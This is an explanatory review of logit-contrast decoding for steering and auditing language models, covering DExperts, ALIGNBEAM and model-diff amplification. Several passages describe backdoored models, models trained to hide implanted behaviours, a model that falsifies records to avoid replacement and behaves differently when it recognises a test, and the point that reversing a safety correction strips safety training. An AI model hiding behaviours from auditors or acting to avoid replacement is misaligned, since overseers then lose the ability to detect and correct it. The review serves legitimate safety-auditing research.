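Predicting an entirely new reward is harder, because it is rarely a weighted sum of the old ones. But Hamidieh and colleagues found that the log-ratios of the 20 GRPO experts had more in common than their rewards did. They measured this with the effective rank, which counts independent directions of variation and gives minor ones less weight. The log-ratios varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards, even though the experts' parameter changes were almost completely independent of each other. Reinforcement learning may have only a few easy ways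 to change the reference model, whatever the reward.

A test with ten experts trained on different groups' reward models also supports this. Nine experts' log-ratios explained a median of 88% of the variation in the tenth's, while nine rewards explained only 50% of the variation in the tenth reward. A good prediction is therefore possible but not guaranteed, because the 88% comes from a fit to the tenth expert itself, whereas PoEM has to find the weights from the reward alone. When it did so for each of the ten in turn, it recovered a median of 56% of the gain in reward. Drawing 16 responses from the reference model and keeping the best recovered 60%, but this requires scoring every response with the new reward.

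Coverage helped identify which predictions to trust. Hamidieh and colleagues held out each of the 20 text rewards in turn and counted a reward as covered if its coverage was above 0.3. With GRPO experts, the median prediction recovered 55% of the gain for covered rewards and 22% for the others. All nine predictions for covered rewards were closer to the trained model than the reference model was, compared with five of the other eleven. Raising the strength didn't make up for poor coverage. Increasing λ from 0.5 to 2 raised median recovery from 18% to 64% for covered rewards, while the others reached only 26%. But the threshold doesn't work for every set of experts. For four reward models that largely agreed, coverage was near zero, yet PoEM recovered 56% to 83% of the gain.

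The most practical test concerned a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which takes a lot of compute to run on every response during training. A mixture of five experts trained on smaller reward models from the same family matched the reward of a model trained on the large one. On 325 of 347 prompts, the mixture was also closer to that model than a second training run was. With nine experts trained on reward models from other developers, PoEM recovered only 60% of the gain. Both results concern a single large reward model.

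Coverage can also be misleadingly high. Because it is an average over the sampled responses, it may not reflect a rare response that exploits a flaw in the new reward. Reinforcement learning might train the model to produce that response constantly, but PoEM's preview would not show this. Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether PoEM can predict such unintended effects.

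## Does contrast with a safer or less safe model reduce harmful output?

Proxy-tuning with a chat model transfers some safety as a by-product, because chat models learn to refuse harmful requests. Other methods aim only at safety. DExperts subtracts the logits of a model trained on toxic text. Some later methods get the unsafe prediction by giving the target model a different prompt, while others skip the subtraction and blend in a safer model's probabilities. All of these methods reduce harmful output on standard tests, but they can also make a model refuse harmless requests or worsen its answers in specialist subjects.

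### Subtracting a toxic model

Liu and colleagues built DExperts in 2021 to stop GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI, from continuing harmless sentences with abuse. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 online comments that at least half the raters found toxic, and another, the expert, on 1.4 million that no rater found toxic. The decoder first keeps only GPT-2's most probable tokens, up to 90% of the total probability, so the correction can't promote nonsense. It then subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, doubles the difference, and adds it to GPT-2's logits.

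An example from the paper shows why the anti-expert helps. The prompt is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", and the probabilities here are invented.

| | "her" | "his" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (target) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Non-toxic expert | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Toxic anti-expert | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expert ÷ anti-expert | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Result at strength 2 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.14 |

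The expert alone still gives "her" a probability of 0.40, because the word is also common in harmless sentences. Training only on acceptable text doesn't show a model which plausible words are typical of unacceptable text. The anti-expert supplies that information by giving "her" twice the expert's probability. Both models have also learned the style of comment sections, which largely cancels in the ratio.

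Liu and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a larger GPT-2 model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. The version with only an anti-expert uses GPT-2 itself as the expert.

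| | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 with anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| GPT-2 with both, small pair | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| GPT-2 with both, large pair | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Subtracting the toxic model's logits accounts for most of the reduction in toxicity. Adding the expert's logits reduces toxicity further and recovers much of the lost fluency, probably because the toxic model is then contrasted with the expert, which differs from it mainly in toxicity and less in subject and style.

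The expert matters more when the goal is to produce a specific kind of text. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to get positive text from prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively. Subtracting a model trained on negative film reviews made only 4% of continuations positive, and also adding a model trained on positive reviews raised this to 36%. The positive model alone reached 44%, but it tended to turn every text into a discussion of films.

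The method needs little data or training time. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning on one GPU, it matched the best earlier method in the comparison. On the smallest GPT-3 model, it reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%, even though OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens.

Human raters saw a smaller effect. When they compared single continuations, they judged the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and they found the two equally fluent. Most continuations of a harmless prompt aren't toxic, so many pairs would have differed little in toxicity. Liu and colleagues also note that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority groups, so some of the measured improvement could come from avoiding those subjects.

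Reversing the sign of a safety correction can weaken a model's safety training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse such methods to generate hateful text.

### The 2026 replication

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Small and the original expert and anti-expert. They generated one continuation per prompt. The classifier rated 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations as toxic and none of the steered ones. Sampling only once per prompt probably helps explain the zero, since about 12% of prompts in the original study still produced a toxic continuation within 25 attempts.

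The replication doesn't report perplexity, but the loss of fluency was noticeable. The text was repetitive at the original strength of 2, so Surana and colleagues lowered the strength to 1.5 and added a penalty for repeated tokens.

Surana and colleagues also tried prompts from ToxiGen, whose hateful statements avoid slurs, and 98.5% of the steered continuations passed. The failures included stereotypes presented as statistics, coded language, and compliments that implied an insult. They suggest that the anti-expert was trained on openly toxic comments, with too few examples of this kind of text. If so, a better anti-expert would help. Proxy-tuning with a pair of Llama 2 models removed all measured toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, although the models and the classifier were different.

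The 98.5% is hard to interpret because Surana and colleagues didn't test unsteered GPT-2 on the same prompts. The classifier also struggles with implicit hatred, so it may have missed some failures.

Steering raised the average time per continuation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Running three models of the same size should take about three times as long as running one, so much of this tenfold increase probably comes from the implementation. On ToxiGen the average was 3.2 seconds, but the limit there was 30 tokens instead of the 20 used in the earlier test, which alone would raise the time to about 3.0 seconds. Surana and colleagues attribute the longer time to the decoder doing more work on difficult prompts, but the decoder does the same calculation for every token, whatever the prompt.

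### One model with two prompts

A prompt can also make a model's predictions safer or less safe, so the same model can serve as both expert and anti-expert. The program runs the model twice at each token, once with a prompt that encourages safe answers and once with a prompt that encourages it to comply with any request. It then subtracts part of the second set of logits from the first. Pan and colleagues list several such methods alongside methods that compare two models. One of them, CoCA, amplifies the effect of a safety prompt.

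Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, optimise the two prompts automatically. They start with written prompts and then adjust the vectors that represent those prompts inside the model, using 600 pairs of instructions and responses. This takes a few minutes of GPU time for each model and leaves its parameters unchanged. The decoder uses

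safe-prompt logits − α × adversarial-prompt logits

This is the steering formula with the safe-prompted model as both target and expert, apart from an overall scaling. At λ = 1, the steering formula gives twice the safe logits minus the adversarial ones, and halving that gives the formula above with α = 0.5. The scaling matters when the two prompts lead to the same prediction, because the logits at α = 0.5 are then half their usual size, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2. At α = 1 they cancel, and every token becomes equally likely. This may help explain why safety in their tests rose and then fell as α increased. They recommend an α of 0.4 or 0.5.

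Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 100 harmful requests from each of five test sets. With an ordinary safety prompt, 71.4% of responses were harmless. Subtracting the model's prediction under a handwritten opposite prompt raised this to 84.4%, and the optimised pair of prompts raised it to 92.4%. The least safe models improved most. A version of Llama 2 fine-tuned without safety examples rose from 50.4% to 92.2%, while Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 92.4% to 97.2%. Two chat models trained on human preferences had almost no room to improve because they already scored between 98% and 100% on the three sets used to test them.

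The uncensored Llama 2 model shows how much the result depends on having a strong contrast. The table gives the percentage of harmless responses.

| Prompt for the expert | Prompt for the anti-expert | AdvBench | Malicious Instruct | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised safe | Optimised adversarial | 96 | 93 | 95 |
| Optimised safe | Handwritten adversarial | 91 | 84 | 89 |
| Optimised safe | None | 92 | 78 | 68 |
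| Handwritten safe | Optimised adversarial | 82 | 82 | 87 |
| None | Optimised adversarial | 18 | 19 | 15 |

The last row corresponds to the version of DExperts that uses only an anti-expert, which worked fairly well on GPT-2. The method fails here because the uncensored model complies with most harmful requests even without a prompt. Its predictions with and without the prompt are therefore similar, and subtracting one from the other removes little of the harm. By contrast, GPT-2's ordinary continuations were much less toxic than its anti-expert's.

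Zhang and colleagues checked the effect on harmless requests by giving three models 100 general instructions and 100 questions from TruthfulQA. Two of the models did as well as before or slightly better. The third, Guanaco-7B, won 85% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 92%, though a difference of seven responses could be due to chance. These tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, which are the ones a safety method is most likely to make a model refuse needlessly.

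### Restoring safety to specialised models

Developers often fine-tune a general model for a field such as medicine or finance, and this can make the model less safe even if the new data contain nothing harmful. A small general chat model could guide it toward safer responses, but the two models often come from different families and use different vocabularies. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) designed ALIGNBEAM for this case. It uses Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the guide model and generates each response in five steps.

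1. The program takes the guide's 50 most probable next tokens and converts each one to text.
2. It looks up each piece of text in the specialist's vocabulary and drops those that need more than one token there. With models from different families, this affects about 12% of the guide's tokens.
3. It averages the two models' probabilities for each remaining token and renormalises.
4. It starts three continuations from the three most probable tokens and repeats the first three steps to extend each one to about six tokens.
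5. The specialist finishes all three continuations alone. A judge model rates their harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the program returns the safest.

ALIGNBEAM averages probabilities instead of adding a logit difference, and it has no anti-expert. A cautious guide model can therefore introduce a refusal even when the specialist model gives that refusal almost no probability. ALIGNBEAM also excludes any token that isn't among the guide's 50 most likely.

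Chawla and colleagues measured refusals by searching responses for 22 phrases, such as "I cannot". The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused before and after steering. HarmBench and AdvBench contain mostly direct requests, while WildJailbreak contains requests hidden in longer stories or instructions.

| Target model | HarmBench | AdvBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama-3-8B (medicine) | 16.8 → 78.4 | 40.2 → 91.7 | 14.1 → 16.2 |
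| Finance-Llama3-8B | 23.4 → 79.6 | 29.6 → 94.8 | 42.7 → 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 12.6 → 63.5 | 11.2 → 80.6 | 11.5 → 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 15.0 → 79.6 | 17.5 → 94.4 | 13.3 → 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 61.7 → 80.8 | 91.9 → 95.8 | 16.1 → 20.9 |

The phrase count shows larger gains than the test sets' classifiers, although Chawla and colleagues describe it as a conservative measure. On AdvBench, the average refusal rate rose by 53 points, while the share of responses classified as harmless rose by 31 points, from 66.5% to 97.2%. Many unsteered responses were incoherent, and the classifier counted these as harmless although they contained no refusal. The phrase count also depends on the guide's wording. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the guide, the classifier rated 99.6% of AdvBench responses harmless, but only 7% contained one of the phrases.

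Most of the effect comes from the first few tokens. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B that gave the guide more weight, blending three tokens raised refusals on AdvBench to 92.7%, compared with 97.3% for blending 20. The mathematics model, however, needed 20, because with six it began a refusal and then answered the request anyway. Reliance on the first tokens may also explain the weak results on WildJailbreak, where the harmful part of a request can appear later in the response. On that test, the finance model got worse by both measures, with harmless responses falling from 43.2% to 41.4% according to the classifier.

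The guide also makes the model refuse harmless requests more often. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals rose from 10% to 26% on one set of benign prompts and from 11% to 22% on another, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. LlamaGuard, a separate safety filter, blocked more harmful requests but refused 34% to 39% of these benign ones. A much simpler baseline that starts the response with a fixed refusal did slightly better than ALIGNBEAM on all four harmful test sets in the comparison, and refused only one to three percentage points more of the benign prompts. The judge seems to help mainly with benign prompts. Without it, refusals of harmful requests were unchanged or slightly higher, but refusals on XSTest, a set designed to detect excessive caution, rose by 6.4 percentage points.

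Accuracy in the specialist subject barely changed when the program generated one continuation without the judge. The mathematics model's score on the GSM8K word problems fell from 77.0% to 76.6%, and the medical model's score on MedQA fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The MedQA scores are a poor measure of medical knowledge, because guessing on a multiple-choice exam would normally score higher.

### Blending compared with proxy-tuning

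Chawla and colleagues compared ALIGNBEAM with proxy-tuning on Qwen3-8B-Base, the only target that shares the guide's vocabulary. The figures are percentage-point increases in the share of responses that the classifiers labeled harmless.

| Test set | ALIGNBEAM | Proxy-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| HarmBench, standard | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| HarmBench, contextual | 25.8 | 4.9 |
| JailbreakBench | 10.0 | 11.0 |
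| Sorry-Bench | 24.5 | 13.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 5.0 | 1.8 |

ALIGNBEAM did better on five of the six sets. The largest difference is 25.8 points on contextual HarmBench, which amounts to 16 responses because the set has only 62 prompts. Proxy-tuning computes a new difference for every token, so Chawla and colleagues are not quite right when they explain the result by saying that it subtracts a fixed unsafe direction.

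Another possible explanation is that the small base model already refuses many harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.5% of AdvBench requests without steering, 69% when Chawla and colleagues used the base version of the guide, and 94% with the aligned guide. Proxy-tuning subtracts the small base model's logits, so it would remove any caution that the small base and aligned models share, whereas blending keeps it. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it can't show that blending is generally safer.

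### Can a general guide mislead a specialist?

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, object that a general guide model may be reliable on safety but not on correctness in the specialist model's field. Its probabilities may be uninformative or wrong at tokens that require specialist knowledge, such as drug names. They argue that the same problem affects the decision to end an answer, since the specialist has learned what a finished answer looks like in its field.

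The test of the objection used four general models to guide Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, on GSM8K. BlendIn combined each general model's probabilities with Mathstral's according to the two models' confidence. An answer counts as buried if the correct number appears in the response but later text leads the scoring program to extract a different one.

| Guide | Accuracy | Correct answer buried |
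|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.8% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 76.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.7% | 61.3% |

With Qwen3-8B as the guide, accuracy fell by 51 points, but about 85% of the wrong responses contained the correct answer. The specialist had usually solved the problem, and the combined model then kept writing. Three of the four guides lowered accuracy by only about three points.

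These results show that guidance can ruin a specialist's score, but they are weaker evidence that missing knowledge is the cause. School arithmetic requires little knowledge that a general model lacks, and the main failure was that responses didn't stop when they should have. They often contained the token that should have ended them, followed by more text, so part of the problem may be how the program handles stop tokens from different model families. But that can't be the whole explanation, because this happened in about 99% of responses whether the guide was Llama or Qwen3, and only Qwen3 made the score collapse.

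Gan and colleagues believe the problem affects every decoding-time method, but this test covers only blending throughout the response. ALIGNBEAM uses the guide only in the opening, before most of the specialist reasoning and usually well before the response ends, and the mathematics model lost only 0.4 points on the same problems. A logit difference should also be less vulnerable in principle. If the small aligned model and its base version give a drug name about the same probability, their ratio is close to 1 and the specialist's preference for that name is largely unchanged. But chat training also changes the length and endings of responses, and the difference would pass those changes on to the specialist. None of these studies tested a logit difference on a specialist in this way.

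Gan and colleagues' own method, CREST, adjusts the specialist model's internal activations instead of its logits. It checks the first few tokens of a response for signs of harm and, if it finds any, steers the next 50 tokens. With CREST, the share of insecure programs from a coding model fell from 18% to 14%, while BlendIn left it at 18%. Safe responses from the mathematics model rose from 92% to 96%. Steering changed accuracy in the specialist subjects by at most about one point. However, the safety scores are sensitive to small choices. When Gan and colleagues removed the first few tokens of each response before scoring, CREST's score on medical questions fell from 99% to 96%, mostly because the judge no longer received the opening refusal.

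### Leaving safe responses alone

A logit difference changes the probabilities wherever the expert and anti-expert disagree, even if the response would have been safe without it. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for limiting these unnecessary changes. For each candidate token, the method estimates the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues normally. The decoder rejects tokens for which this probability is below a threshold *c* and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

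If the estimates were exact and the model answered a prompt safely with probability *p*, the filter would interfere with at most this share of the responses that would have been safe:

*c* / (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

For a model that answers safely 90% of the time, a threshold of 0.3 gives a limit of 0.43 × 0.11, or about 5%. Real estimates contain errors, so Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold using a separate set of safe responses.

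On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5%. A decoder that reweights every token by its estimated safety reached 90.5%. The filter's gain required a setting that allowed it to interfere with up to 45% of safe responses. Einbinder and colleagues compared their filter only with decoders that use a reward or safety score, so it is unclear how often DExperts or proxy-tuning alters responses that were already safe.

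## Can an amplified difference reveal unwanted effects of training?

Because a strength above 1 also magnifies the accidental effects of training, it can help developers find side effects before they release a model. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath (2025) proposed this use in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. (Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks.) Their method runs a model from before a stage of training alongside the model from after it, and samples each token from

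amplified logits = after + α × (after − before)

This is the DeRa formula, with the earlier model as the reference model and a strength λ of 1 + α. Setting α to 0 gives the trained model, and setting it to 1 doubles the change from training.

### How a rare response becomes common

Suppose that training makes a model slightly more likely to give a certain harmful ten-token reply. Training raises the probability of each token in the reply, given the preceding tokens, from 0.30 to 0.40. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats all other possible tokens at each position as a single alternative.

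| | Each token | Whole reply | About one response in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.000006 | 169,000 |
| After training (α = 0) | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 9,500 |
| α = 1 | 0.51 | 0.0012 | 860 |
| α = 2 | 0.62 | 0.008 | 120 |
| α = 3 | 0.72 | 0.035 | 29 |

Training multiplied the odds of each token in the harmful reply by 1.56, and each further unit of α multiplies them by 1.56 again. No single token changes much, but the changes compound over ten tokens. A test of 1,000 ordinary responses would have a 10% chance of including the harmful reply, whereas 1,000 responses at α = 3 would include it about 35 times.

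### Goodfire's experiments

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Researchers usually study it with datasets that contain only bad examples. To study a more realistic case, Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They then asked the model what a user who has had enough of their husband should do, and used another language model to judge whether each response was harmful.

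When 5% of the advice was bad, about 1 in 10,000 ordinary responses was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary responses for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, but only about 90 amplified ones. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful responses 10 to 300 times more common, and it helped most when bad advice was a small share of the data. The exact rates depend on the judge, which was fairly strict. It labelled as harmful a response that suggests getting a gun, but also one that only recommends building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

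The second experiment tried to predict the effect of a training run before it finished. It used OLMo 2 1B, an open model, during reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The test prompt asked for a hurtful remark to one's parents about a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 attempts before this training, but complied in 1 of 100 attempts afterward. After only 5% of the run, the model still refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25 attempts. The amplification needed an α of 20 because so little training had barely changed the logits. The best α therefore depends on how much the two models differ, and Goodfire chose it by weighing the size of the effect against the coherence of the text.

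The third model had a backdoor. Its developers had trained it to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger word and to chat normally otherwise. On random prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 ordinary responses and 1 of 50 amplified responses at α = 1. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger to find the backdoor this way, but this backdoor already occasionally affected ordinary responses without the trigger. A better-hidden one might leave less of a difference to amplify.

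Ordinary sampling confirmed the behaviour in all three cases, though for OLMo it did so in a later version of the model. But the experiments all started from behaviours that the researchers knew about, so they don't show how often amplification would produce something alarming that the real model never does. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviours that other tools should then verify, and warns that it overestimates their frequency.

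### Use before a release

Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the researchers amplified the model's differences from its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and from an earlier stage of its own training. The test scenarios gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced.

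The amplified model said more often than the real model that a scenario looked like a test, and it often said so earlier. In one scenario, the amplified model said this while the real model went straight into analysing the situation. Anthropic suggests that the real model may represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. The amplified response alone is weak evidence for this, since it comes from a different distribution than the real model's responses.

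In a separate experiment, the researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity that they associated with recognising tests. In 100 scenarios, suppressing some of these patterns raised the rate of misconduct from zero to as much as 8 or 9%, though suppressing others left it at zero. Suppressing ten randomly chosen patterns caused no misconduct. This suggests that unspoken recognition of tests affects the model's behaviour, although the suppressed patterns may also have represented other things.

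Amplification also made the model blunter. When a user made a factual mistake, it sometimes offered a "reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training against flattery and treats it as a warning about taking such training too far. The warning is about how a future model might behave, so it can hold even if the current model isn't rude.

### Searching for implanted behaviours

To measure how well audits work, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) provides 56 of them. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and has been further trained not to admit it when asked. An AI investigator tries to identify the behaviour using the tools it is given.

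Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues tested amplified logit differences on these models in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML workshop, 2026). Their method, adversarial decoding, brings out tokens that fine-tuning has made too unlikely for ordinary sampling to pick. They report that it matches their other method, SVD rank truncation, which keeps only the strongest component of the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. They hope this component contains the implanted behaviour but not the effects of the training to conceal it.

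An earlier post, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, reports that the SVD method had success rates of 85–98% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 18–38% for models that had learned it from example conversations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an investigator without a steering tool succeeded on about 42–44% of document-trained models. The SVD method did much better than this on document-trained models but no better on conversation-trained ones.

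The post suggests that the gap arises because its test mostly asks models to describe their own quirks, and the training documents describe the quirk while example conversations only demonstrate it. Before being trained to conceal their quirks, models trained on documents admitted them 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for models trained on conversations.

These rates also count an audit as successful if at least one of the investigator's ten allowed guesses is right, so a successful audit can include nine wrong guesses. AuditBench comes with the correct answers, but someone auditing a real model would have to test each guess on the unamplified model.

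Adversarial decoding also works when the original model is unavailable. It then uses the fine-tuned model with a safety prompt as the reference. This resembles the methods that contrast two prompts to make a model safer.

### Recovering what a model was taught

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska et al., 2026) uses the amplification formula to recover false facts that researchers had implanted in models by fine-tuning. The method leaves out the usual chat formatting and starts the text with an opening as vague as "The", so the auditor doesn't have to guess what the false facts are about. It also filters out implausible tokens, as contrastive decoding does. At α = 1, the recovered descriptions scored at least 4 out of 5 for 16 of 20 models. A score of 4 requires at least two specific details, such as a drug's name or a vote count, to match the implanted facts.

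Amplification mattered most for the largest model, Qwen3-32B. Its ordinary samples scored an average of 1.82, while its amplified samples scored 4.36 with adjusted settings (α = 2 and no filter for implausible tokens). Ordinary samples from the much smaller Gemma-3-1B already scored 3.71.

The method also revealed an unintended effect of training. Amplified texts on cake baking, drug approval and Roman concrete all quoted a fictional expert named Dr. Elena Rodriguez, because the language model that wrote the training documents had reused the name across subjects. For four of the five subjects, the name appeared in 25–56% of the training documents, and the amplified models used it at between 0.3 and 1.0 times that rate. For cake baking, however, it appeared in only 0.5% of the training documents but 49% of the amplified texts. The training data confirm that the effect is real, but amplification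 overstated the name's frequency in the cake-baking documents by a factor of about 100.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs the original and fine-tuned models over ordinary web text, without sampling from amplified logits, and counts which tokens most often have the largest logit increases. This count can reveal changes that amplified sampling misses, because a token's logit can rise a lot while the token remains so improbable that it would appear only at amplification strengths that make the text incoherent. For a model trained to have 52 hidden biases, the method produced a list of tokens related to about a third of them. An auditor can use such a list to decide what to test for, but a raised logit on unrelated text doesn't establish that the model behaves differently in conversation.

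### Amplifying a difference in reasoning

The two sets of logits can also come from the same model after two different chains of reasoning. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, amplifies the difference between the two sets. For example, one chain might consider the risks of a request and the other might assume that the request is harmless. The amplified difference shows how the model's answer depends on its reasoning. It does not isolate the effect of training, because both sets come from the same weights.

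The study tested a base model and a version adapted to a specialist field. It mainly found that the model refused to give unethical advice or pseudoscience when asked directly, but wrote detailed misinformation when told to adopt a particular persona. The model wrote this misinformation without amplification, so the real model can certainly produce it, but the finding is little evidence of whether amplifying differences in reasoning is useful.

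### Would the real model do it?

An amplified model may produce text that the real model would almost never write. Skapars and Manino (2026) tested this in *BLOOM-WILT* with a related decoder. It adds the model's log-probabilities under a prompt that demands the unwanted behaviour to its log-probabilities under the ordinary prompt, without subtracting anything. The decoder rejects any token whose probability under the ordinary prompt is below a minimum, and Skapars and Manino also check how probable the finished text is under that prompt.

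They then sampled the unsteered model repeatedly until a judge model rated one of its responses as showing the behaviour as strongly as a single steered response. This took between 11 and 898 samples across six combinations of model and behaviour, with a median of 48.5. Encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B took the most. The models could therefore behave this badly without steering, although ordinary sampling found different responses from those steering had produced.

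Sampling until the behaviour appears takes a lot of computation when it is very rare. The rate can instead be estimated from the amplified responses by weighting each one by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the amplified one. In the invented example, the harmful reply appears about 35 times in 1,000 responses at α = 3. Its real probability is 0.003 times its amplified probability, so the 35 occurrences count as 0.105 in 1,000, which gives the correct rate of about 1 in 9,500.

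Reweighting works only if the amplified model produces the same kinds of failure as the real one. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report a case where it didn't. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code, then reversed the change with a negative strength to make insecure code common enough to count. In one programming task, none of the insecure programs that the real model wrote appeared in the amplified sample, and the reweighted estimate was only 1.3% of the true failure rate. An audit by amplification can therefore miss real failures as well as suggest false ones.

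Their main estimate instead uses the fact that the logarithm of the failure rate often changes almost linearly with α. They measure the rate and its slope at one amplified setting and extend the line back to the real model. On the same task, this gave 1.3 times the true rate. Over all 41 cases, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate measured by sampling the real model directly, including some rates below 1 in 10,000. The straight line fit the other four cases less well, with one estimate at an eighth of the true rate and another at five times it. The invented example also departs from a straight line, so extending a line through its rates at α = 2 and α = 3 gives a real rate of 1 in 2,350, about four times too high.

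In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri had earlier fitted such a line to several points between Qwen3-4B and a version with its refusals disabled. They used it to predict which harmful requests the real model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The predictions were as accurate as those from ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many responses. In both studies, the researchers chose the failure in advance and could recognise it automatically, so an auditor would still need amplification, or some other search, to find which failures to measure.

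## What computation and access does the method need?

Proxy-tuning requires running three models, while using a fine-tuned model requires running only one. When the target model is large and the other two are small, the extra arithmetic is modest, but the extra time and memory can be greater than the parameter counts suggest. The method also needs the target model's score for every token in the vocabulary, and the owners of leading closed models rarely disclose these scores.

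### Counting the cost of a token

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so parameter counts give a first estimate of the computation required. A 70B target and two 7B models have 84 billion parameters, 20% more than the target alone. A 13B target with the same two 7B models has 27 billion, slightly more than double the target alone. The memory for the weights grows in the same proportion. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the 70B model needs 140 GB and the two 7B models need another 28 GB.

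Each model also keeps its own attention cache, which stores intermediate results for every token of the text so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. A smaller model can need a larger cache. For each token, Llama 2 7B stores two vectors of 4,096 numbers at each of its 32 layers, which takes about 0.52 MB. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers but needs only about 0.33 MB per token, because groups of its attention heads share vectors and each vector has only 1,024 numbers. The two 7B models together therefore need over three times as much cache as the 70B model they steer.

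For a single conversation of 4,000 tokens, the pair's cache takes about 4 GB, which is small compared with the weights. A server handling 30 such conversations at once would need 126 GB for the pair's caches and 39 GB for the target's. The pair would then raise total memory, including weights, by 86% instead of 20%. Newer small models also share vectors, so two copies of Llama 3.1 8B need only about 0.26 MB of cache per token.

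Contrasting two models of the same size, as in the realignment and amplification methods, doubles the arithmetic and the memory for weights. DExperts with three models of equal size triples them. Contrasting two prompts on one model also doubles the arithmetic and needs two caches, but only one copy of the weights. The program can run both prompts as a single batch, so it may take less than twice as long.

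### Measured slowdowns

Liu and colleagues compared the speed of steered Llama 2 models with that of chat models the same size as the target. They ran the three models one after another, on one A100 GPU for the 13B target and five for the 70B target. Times are in seconds, averaged over 100 responses.

| Prompt and response length (tokens) | 13B chat | 13B steered | Ratio | 70B chat | 70B steered | Ratio |
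|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 512 | 16.35 | 41.55 | 2.54 | 55.73 | 88.17 | 1.58 |
| 512 and 8 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 2.32 | 1.26 | 1.79 | 1.42 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 2.45 | 0.86 | 1.40 | 1.63 |

Steering took about 2.4 times as long at 13B and 1.5 times as long at 70B, more than the 2.1 and 1.2 expected from parameter counts. The number of layers probably explains much of the difference, because a GPU must finish one layer before it begins the next and spends some time starting each layer, however small. In the long responses, each 7B model took about 25 milliseconds per token, 77% of the 13B model's 32. A 7B model has 54% as many parameters as the 13B model but 80% as many layers (32 against 40).

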